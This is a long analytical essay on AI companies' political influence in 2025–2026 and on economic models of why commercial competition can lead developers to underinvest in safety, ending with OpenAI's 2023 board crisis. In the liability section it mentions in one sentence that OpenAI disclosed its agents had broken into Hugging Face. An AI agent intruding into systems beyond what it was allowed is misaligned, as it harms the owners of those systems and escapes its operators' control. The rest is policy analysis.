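
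### The New York primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes in, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

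The network that spent more money lost, but it is harder to say whether Leading the Future, which spent less, caused the result. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, who endorsed him, as did the governor. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent on attacking Bores. The attack may even have helped Bores at first. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) wrote that Bores had not been close to the front of a crowded field when the network targeted him, and that the publicity gave him a boost.

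Leading the Future defeated a determined opponent, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and disowned both networks in his victory speech. He may vote on AI the same way that opponent would have.

Attacks like this can also influence politicians who are not the target. In 2024, the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other legislators could see that the same might happen to them. If a legislator drops an AI bill to avoid such a campaign, nobody outside the office may ever know, so election results probably understate this kind of influence.

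The industry's money became less frightening to legislators in 2026, and those who feared it in 2025 now have at least as much reason to fear the voters. Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat despite the crypto industry's $64 million. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's political giving that he cancelled a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

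### Officials with past, future or present interests

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry that government oversees. An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it, even if no one has offered them a job. A former official who now works for the developer knows who is drafting a rule and which arguments persuade them. Officials who come from industry bring useful knowledge, but they may still own shares in their former employers.

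The best-known European example of the revolving door is Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, who became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral. Birhane and colleagues surveyed 100 news articles and found ten revolving-door cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, two American and two British, the official still owned part of a company while in office.

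An official who owns shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest when regulating it. If the shares are worth $1 million and a new rule would reduce their value by 10%, signing the rule costs the official $100,000. The official may sign it anyway, or may oppose it for good reasons. Because others can't observe the official's motives, ethics rules usually require officials to sell such shares or stay out of the decision.

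A government that refused to hire anyone from the AI industry would have trouble understanding it, and many capable people would not take a public job if it barred them from returning to the industry. These are good reasons to hire experts but weak reasons to let them keep their shares. None of the ten cases shows what the official would have decided without the industry job or financial stake. The conservative critic Michael Toscano told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was so unpopular because his main adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, represented Big Tech. Sacks may have shaped the policy, but Trump may have chosen him because they already agreed.

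### What companies tell regulators

Regulators often depend on a company for facts about its own products. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a proposal and invites written comments from anyone, which it must consider. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 that companies with large budgets could win this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle. She called this information capture.

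In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They collected 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies, along with nearly 13,700 comments. They removed mass-produced duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations. When they tested it against documents they had marked by hand, it missed between one in ten and one in five citations, depending on their form.

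Companies cited fewer sources in their comments than any other group except individuals. A company comment of typical length contained about four citations, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups contained more than nine. Government bodies cited about twice as much as companies, and trade associations about 1.7 times as much. Companies cited mostly websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

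Companies also did not rely unusually heavily on their own work. Over half of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Of those 38, only ten were businesses, while thirteen were civil society groups and nine were universities. However, 64% of the companies' own research articles that they cited had not yet passed peer review, an unusually high share.

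Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture. That is a fair reading of the citations, but citations measure only part of what worried Wagner, who was concerned about volume. Because the comparison adjusts for the length of each comment, it would not reveal companies that overwhelmed an agency with long submissions. Businesses also wrote more of the comments (709) than any other group. The most valuable thing a developer can give a regulator may be an unpublished test result, which it can share without citing anything.

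The researchers also could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a rule. Studies of other kinds of regulation disagree about how much comments matter. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But in an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. He thinks agencies cite such comments partly to protect themselves in court. A rule's preamble may therefore cite an AI company's comment that had no effect on the rule.

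Companies can also influence the research that regulators read. Developers control much of the data and computing power that academics need, pay for doctoral places and joint grants, and let professors draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Industry money has biased research on tobacco and drugs, so it is reasonable to worry about AI research too. But nobody has yet shown that an AI company's grant influenced a finding that then led to a clause in a law. Large technology companies sponsor the conference that accepted Birhane and colleagues' paper on corporate capture, so sponsorship doesn't always keep out criticism.

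### Arguments against regulation

A company can also influence a rule by changing what officials and voters think the rule would do. Birhane and colleagues found arguments of this kind in 49 of the 100 articles they studied. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it creates red tape, in 15. Other arguments were that a country would fall behind its rivals or become less competitive. In eight articles, officials adopted the industry's point of view and the competitiveness argument also appeared.

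These arguments can be true. Badly designed rules slow useful products, and a country whose rules eliminate its own producers of a technology will probably import it. If a company profits from an argument, that is a reason to check it, and a regulator can do so by asking which product the rule would have delayed, by how long and at what cost. The argument is much weaker if nobody can answer.

Some companies ask for more evidence before anyone regulates AI. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with how little evidence businesses cite in their own comments, and suggest it may be a way of delaying regulation. They may be right about the delay, but the inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because people who propose a new rule normally have to show that it is needed, while a company that opposes the rule can just say that they haven't.

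AI companies can also use safety as an argument against regulation. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) for the view that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. Suppose a legislature is considering mandatory government tests for new models. The developers reply that they already run better tests, and offer to publish a common standard. The legislators, who lack the technical expertise to assess this claim, drop the bill and accept the standard. The tests may be excellent, but the developers alone decide what counts as passing and can weaken the tests at any time.

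This could happen without dishonesty. Developers often do have the best tests, and a voluntary standard may be all that a government will accept. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its signatories could hardly have forced Trump to write a statute. A company can also use the same technical work to argue for a law, as Anthropic does. One way to test Yew and Judge's claim is to see how a company responds when a legislature proposes to make the company's own standard compulsory. If the company objects, it probably valued the standard mainly as a way to avoid law.

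### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to map all of these methods together. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence through markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The results are useful as a catalogue of what companies do but, as the researchers accept, are weaker evidence of how much they do it.

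Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that experts had put together while discussing regulatory capture and, as expected, all 25 contained examples of it. The researchers sampled the other 75 from relevant Reuters stories, which they found by systematically searching three periods around international AI summits. Eleven of these contained no capture mechanism. The choice of articles made a large difference, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters stories. Lobbying isn't rare, since the filings show companies doing it every quarter, but Reuters doesn't mention it very often when it covers a summit.

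The marking also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44 and none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism on which they could not agree. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a sentence that one reader missed, but two people who both expect to find capture may also persuade each other that it is there. A different pair might have reached a total well above or below 249.

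Birhane and colleagues write that they do not try to measure the extent or causes of capture, and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Capture may be an emergency, but their results can't establish that it is.

They also count breaking the law as a mechanism of capture. Outside public argument, the mechanisms they listed most often were disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, mostly on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. But capture requires a policy outcome, and when a developer copies books illegally, the copyright rules stay the same and a court can still enforce them. Some of the alleged offences are also uncertain, because a company that says its use of copyrighted text is legal has misinterpreted the law only if the courts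 ultimately disagree.

Breaking the law can lead to capture, however. If a company persuades officials not to enforce a rule, the rule has in effect changed, and this is capture if the public loses by it. Birhane and colleagues say that the Trump administration halted oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of people's financial data. That would be capture if the allegation was sound and Meta's influence caused the halt. A company may also break a rule so widely that legislators decide to legalise what it does. In both cases the capture lies in what the officials did, so it would be clearer to record lawbreaking separately and count it as capture only when a change in policy or enforcement follows.

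### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Outsiders can compare what companies asked for in the European Union's AI Act with what they got, because EU institutions published their positions at several stages. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. It mainly regulated uses of AI, with strict duties for "high risk" uses such as hiring. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version that covered foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many purposes. It required every developer of such a model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

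OpenAI lobbied against classifying its GPT models as inherently high risk, and neither the European Parliament's version of the EU AI Act nor the final law did so. That doesn't show that the lobbying changed the outcome. There was also a good case for OpenAI's position, since the risk depends on how a model is used, and the same model can write birthday cards or screen job applicants.

A bigger dispute came in November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. This would have replaced the duties the Parliament had proposed with something close to self-regulation. The proposal suited European developers, especially Mistral, where Cédric O was by then an adviser.

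The proposal only partly succeeded. The agreement of December 2023 put binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models, despite opposition from companies that wanted no binding rules. The Parliament had voted for a broad duty to assess and reduce serious risks, but the agreement limited it to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which very few models had reached at the time, so most developers avoided the duty. The law also exempted developers who release their models openly from some of the paperwork.

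It's fair to conclude that the campaign against the Parliament's text weakened it, but it is much harder to say how much the companies contributed. The French government had its own reasons to protect a national champion, and it might have done the same if Mistral had never hired a former minister. A threshold can also be good policy, because it spares a small company with a weak model from rules meant for the most powerful models.

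The Act left much of the detail for the most powerful models to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from developers, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say the drafts became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The final code requires signatories to assess four dangers in every case: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It does not require them to assess discrimination in every case.

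Companies had lobbied for a narrower code, so the critics' explanation is plausible. Another possible explanation is that the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, whereas much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants. Choosing between the explanations would require knowing the drafters' reasons for each deletion. Meta refused to sign even the final version, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, so Meta at least did not think the companies had shaped the code to suit themselves.

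Birhane and colleagues say that the European Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it had fully come into force. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The American fight over state laws

In the United States, the main demand of OpenAI and the investors behind Leading the Future has been federal preemption of state AI laws. They argue that a company cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules, and that states might hold back a technology that matters to the whole country. This is a serious argument when the federal government has rules of its own, but if it has none, preemption just removes the state rules.

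In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in its comment on the Trump administration's AI plan. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban failed despite industry lobbying and a Congress controlled by the industry's party allies, because many Republicans also wanted their states to be able to protect children and consumers.

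In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose rules the administration considered too burdensome, and called for legislation from Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order did not ban these laws, although Birhane and colleagues describe it that way. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

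In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt the framework. A company had requested such an override in a comment less than a year earlier, and the request had now become the president's official position, though not a law.

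Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for limits on political spending, says in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies and donors gave millions to Trump's inauguration and received clear "returns" in influence over policy. Trump's order on state AI laws came after the donations and gave the industry much of what it had asked for. But he was already sympathetic to the industry's position, having promised during his campaign to repeal his predecessor's AI rules. The donations may have helped turn that sympathy into an order that dealt specifically with state laws, but it is difficult to find evidence that they changed his mind.

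The preemption case also shows why it is often easier to use influence to stop a law than to pass one. A bill needs a majority in the House, normally 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation could not pass without those 60 Senate votes. The 60-vote requirement protects the industry from federal safety rules it dislikes, but it also protects state laws, because preemption requires a federal law too. If Congress does nothing, California and New York keep their AI laws, and supporters of those laws need only 41 senators to block a preemption bill.

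*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Congress had not adopted a national system overriding state AI laws by the November election, in which Democrats won control of Congress. The new members of the House will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws and had Public First's support. A federal override could still pass as part of a bargain. Some Democrats favour a single national standard, and the three candidates on whom Leading the Future had spent the most by the spring were all Democrats. Anthropic, which opposed the ten-year ban, has asked Congress for federal rules on transparency and audits, so it might accept an override if the federal rules were strong enough. Congress would then have to decide how much state regulation to give up in exchange for federal rules, and companies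 on both sides will lobby over that decision.

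## Why profit can lead a developer to spend too little on safety

Critics expect developers to test their models too little before release, even if everyone involved is honest and competent. The argument, which economists made about other industries long before AI, has four premises.

### Four premises

Some of the harm from an AI model is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who neither make the model nor buy it. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital pays for the damage even if it was never the developer's customer.

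The harm is also hard to trace. The hospital would have to find out whether the attackers used an AI model, which one, and whether a more careful developer would have stopped them. If the attackers used three models and a lot of ordinary software, even a well-informed court would struggle to say how much of the damage one company caused.

Delay costs sales, since nobody can buy a model while the developer is still testing it.

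Finally, rivals may not wait, so a customer who can't get a new model from one company this month may buy a competitor's and stay with it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, lists harm to third parties and the market share lost through delay among the market failures that weaken developers' incentives to invest in safety. A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers pursuing their own interests leave society worse off than it could be. The evidence that such failures reduce safety investment in AI is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. Early commercial airlines, for example, had high fixed costs and thin profit margins, and some cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive.

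### A test that costs $60 million

Suppose a developer's new model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage, and a $60 million safety test would reduce that chance to 1%. The test would cut the expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) from $200 million to $100 million. Society would gain $100 million from a test that costs $60 million, so the developer ought to run it.

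Now suppose the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage, or $2 billion, and other people would bear the rest. The test then saves the developer 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. Running the test would lose the developer $40 million, so the developer skips it.

If the law made the developer pay for all the damage, the test would save it the full $100 million, so it would run the test. But this works only if the developer can pay. If everything it owns is worth $3 billion, it can't lose more than that, however large the accident. The test is then worth only $30 million to the developer, so it skips the test again. Legal scholars call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay money it doesn't have.

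In this example, the developer runs the test only if it expects to pay at least 60% of the damage. It might expect to pay less because liability is weak, because it lacks assets, or because harm is difficult to trace. If victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, even a very rich developer would expect to pay $5 billion on average and skip the test.

A company driven by profit can still spend money on safety. The developer that bears a fifth of the damage would run the test if it cost $15 million. The argument doesn't prove that developers spend too little now. A real developer does not know whether a test would cut the risk from 2% to 1% or only to 1.5%. If it cut the risk only to 1.5%, the test would be worth $50 million to society, less than it costs, and skipping it would be right.

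### When a rival does not wait

The example leaves out delay and competition, which can lead developers to spend too little on safety even when they are fully liable. Suppose two developers each have to pay for all the damage their own models do, and both can afford it. Each can run the $60 million test, but testing delays the release. If only one of them delays, it loses $50 million of profit to the other. The table shows one developer's gain or loss compared with neither running the test.

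| | The rival tests | The rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer tests** | Gains $40 million | Loses $10 million |
| **The developer skips the test** | Gains $50 million | No change |

Whatever the rival does, the developer makes $10 million more by skipping the test. The rival is in the same position, so both skip it, although each would be $40 million better off if both tested. The developer that delays loses $50 million, but society loses little of it because the other developer earns it instead. Competition can therefore make a developer treat caution as more expensive than it is for society.

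### The race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models an extreme version of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner matters. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range that starts at zero, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

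A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team minds losing depends on a quantity called enmity. When enmity is 0, a team values a rival's successful AI as much as its own, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own choice, for three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everyone's. The probabilities of disaster below come from putting numbers into their formulas. "Range" is the highest capability a team could have, so a range of 2 means differences in skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

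| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

A race to build AI is safer when the teams are less hostile to one another, and usually more dangerous when more teams compete. Surprisingly, it is always safest when teams know nothing about their position in the race. Each precaution such a team drops raises its chance of winning only a little, and makes its AI riskier if it would have won anyway.

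When teams have full information about each other, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leading team is 0.25 ahead and enmity is 1, which means the second team gets nothing if the leader wins. The second team then has nothing to lose by dropping all precautions. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could take full precautions and still win.

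This result doesn't by itself justify letting developers keep their progress secret, because it depends on a strong assumption. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where a small lead only somewhat improves the chance of winning. When rivals learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is large and cut safety drastically if it is small. The first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

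Small leads do not seem very decisive among AI developers today. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars and release new models every few months, and a company that falls behind can catch up within months. The 2013 result would matter more if one breakthrough could put a company permanently ahead. Even then, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach agreements.

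### Stopping only if others stop

Knowing what rivals are doing affects a developer differently from knowing how good they are. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

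In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why with a model of two companies whose profits grow as their own technology advances and shrink as their rival's does. Advancing whichever technology is ahead risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Each company decides when to stop advancing its technology and cannot restart. If one company stops, the risk remains because its rival may continue.

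A company in this model compares the growth in profits from another year of development with that year's risk of disaster. If profits would grow by 10% and the risk is 4%, it continues. Once the risk exceeds the growth in profits, it would like to stop, but only if its rival stops too. In the model, a disaster costs the companies only their profits, so they can accept a 4% yearly risk even if everyone else would find it appalling.

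If two companies are racing to develop a technology, each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. Each can stop because it knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out only after a long delay, stopping first gives the rival an advantage, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection mostly helps, but it also tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If each company thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

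The model suggests that a pause would depend on companies being able to check on one another, but it can't show how real companies would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

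The researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but choices did not differ significantly between maximums of 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely after both players had chosen safely, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each person's first choice.

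Someone should repeat this experiment with the rival's conduct as the main prediction. The experiment is still useful because the risk fell entirely on the person who took it. This suggests that competition can encourage risk-taking even without an externality, although volunteers playing a short game may behave quite differently from a company with lawyers and a board.

### When customers pay for safety

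In the race models, precautions only slow a company down. But if customers want a safe product, a company can also win sales by making one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this possibility for a developer that sells one model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a fine.

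In Tsoy's model, the developer, which he calls the provider, first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. The client businesses each negotiate a fee with the developer, then decide how much safety data of their own to add. Finally, the clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. The developer and clients all try to maximise profit and anticipate the later steps.

More data makes accidents rarer, so a client's accident cost for each unit it sells is:

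accident cost = b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the number of examples the client adds and *n* is the number the provider collected. The constant *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and *β* (beta) sets how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent *ρ* (rho), between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's general data because it suits a client's business less well than the client's own. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1, then 10,000 examples from the provider reduce accident costs as much as 100 from the client. If the client then adds 100 examples, its accident cost halves.

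Clients add data until another example would cost more than it saves. If the provider collects more data, clients collect less, but the total never falls.

Competing clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas imply that each client aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would be best for the industry's profits when there are five clients, their products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and *β* equals 1.

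That is too much only from the industry's point of view, though when competition is intense it can also exceed the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, the sum of profits and customers' benefits from the product. But market welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. In the model, competition also reduces the clients' profits, and with them the return on making each sale safer.

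The provider has a different problem, because it has to invest before it negotiates its fees. Suppose it could spend $6 million on data that would be worth $1 million to each of ten clients. The industry would gain $4 million overall. But if each client agrees to hand over only half of its gain, the provider recovers $5 million and loses $1 million. Together, the clients would be willing to pay for the better model, but each negotiates alone. The provider may therefore invest too little. It doesn't always, because it can also charge for the advantage that safety gives clients over their rivals. It invests more when clients pay a subscription than when they pay by the token, as most of Anthropic's business customers do.

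A minimum safety standard for the provider or its clients raises total investment in the model if it requires more than they would do anyway, but it also reduces profits. Clients may stop using AI if their own standard is too strict, and a provider that can't cover the cost of its standard may leave the market. For example, a provider that earns $30 million would do better to close than to absorb $40 million in new costs that it can't pass on. A subsidy would avoid this, but someone has to pay for it. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator has achieved.

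The model's most important limit is that it leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers fairly small, frequent errors, such as rude or unqualified answers, which fall steadily as training data grows. A business may pay more for a chatbot that won't embarrass it, but it has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same chatbot to attack a hospital. Market pressure is therefore likely to do the most to prevent accidents that customers notice, and the least to prevent the $10 billion accident in the earlier example.

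### Reputation

A developer whose model causes a well-known accident may lose customers who were not harmed by it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that this risk could give companies a stronger long-term reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. In the example of the $60 million test, a developer that bore a fifth of the damage and expected to lose $4 billion of future profit after an accident would be barely willing to run the test.

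Reputation only works if people find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* makes this explicit.

That 2020 paper describes a race in which two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety has some chance of being exposed, after which nobody uses its product. If ignoring safety makes a team one and a half times as fast as a careful rival, its share rises from 50% to 60%. Leaving aside the risk of an accident, ignoring safety then increases the team's expected share if the chance of exposure is below one in six. Reputation is therefore a weak incentive when outsiders cannot see what precautions a company took or cannot connect an accident with its model.

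Developers also share a reputation. A serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power. This gives developers a reason to care about each other's safety, but it also means that a careless developer does not bear the whole loss from its mistake, and careful ones can suffer for it.

### Liability and insurance

Liability addresses the externality directly by making developers pay for the harm they cause others, provided that victims can prove who caused it and the developer can pay. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but a victim would find it much harder to prove a case against an anonymous attacker. Larger companies can pay for more damage. Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident, but no developer could pay for one that killed millions of people.

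The effect of liability also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. If overconfident managers believe the test would cut the chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, they will value it at $10 million even under full liability.

Whether the law places liability on the developer or on its business customers may make little difference to safety spending. In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the customers' existing liability to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and its investment in safety stays the same. New liability can raise investment if more safety data would prevent the accidents. The result about shifting liability applies to businesses that bargain with the developer, and not to third parties, who pay no fee that could be adjusted to offset the change.

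Insurance can help when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can act like private regulators by charging careless companies more, inspecting their practices, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where companies take less care because someone else will pay for their losses. Whether insurance makes accidents less likely depends on which effect is stronger.

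If the law required the developer that owns $3 billion to insure the other $7 billion of possible damage, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would ask for $140 million without the test and $70 million with it. The test would then save the developer $70 million in premiums and $30 million in its own expected losses, so the developer would run it. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had run the test, it would charge the same price either way. The test would then save the developer only $30 million, and the developer would skip it.

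The developer wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because the policy would cover damage that the developer could never have paid for anyway, so Trout thinks lawmakers would have to require it. He recommends requiring it only for catastrophic risks, through a specialised insurer that covers a few major developers and that they preferably own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, since that wouldn't transfer the risk to anyone else.

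Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research. His case also depends on insurers being able to price the risk of rare disasters that have never happened. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people outside the market, because the market already gives companies some reason to prevent smaller accidents involving their own customers.

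### Cooperation between developers

If two developers skip a test only because each fears the other will skip it, they could agree to run it together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

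Developers already do some of this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that pays for independent safety research. In March 2025 the group announced an agreement to share information, though few details are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. Sharing safety research makes particular sense because the research is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so a company that pays for it alone gives some of the benefit to its rivals.

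These activities cost the companies few sales. An agreement to delay releases would cost them more, and each company would have a reason to break it. In the earlier example, a developer that promised to run the test and then secretly skipped it would gain $10 million. The agreement would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than $10 million, which would have to be larger still if cheating sometimes went undetected.

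The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. It also says that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because the frameworks are new and there are no standard external audits. Still, commercial pressure does not always keep developers from taking precautions. Several applied stronger safeguards in 2025 when they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold.

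Antitrust law is another obstacle, since a joint pause could violate it. Felstead argues that even the possibility of an investigation may discourage companies from useful cooperation, and proposes that Congress or the regulators state clearly what they allow. But a pause that prevents accidents could also protect the leading companies' prices. Letting companies share only test results and accident reports would raise this concern much less than letting them coordinate release dates, but each developer would still be free to release first.

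## How commercial pressure enters safety decisions inside AI companies

The race models treat a developer as a single person who weighs safety against profit. A real company has directors, investors, staff who own shares, safety teams that compete with product teams for computing power, and written rules that its leaders can change. Commercial pressure can affect who has the final say over a release, what resources safety teams get, how long they have to test a model, and what the rules require when a rival is ahead. Critics point to examples of all four at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies give other explanations for these decisions, and in 2026 both also made safety decisions that slowed them down and probably cost them money.

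### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity. Training large models soon cost more than its donors would give, and a nonprofit can't sell shares. So in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at a hundred times their investment for the earliest ones. The nonprofit's board controlled this company and owed its duty to the mission, so in principle it could stop a profitable product without investors' approval.

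OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

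The evidence that money overruled safety here is thin. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused it. The employees may also simply have thought the board was wrong. The episode does show the limits of the board's power. Directors with no financial stake could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff and its main investor, who both wanted him back.

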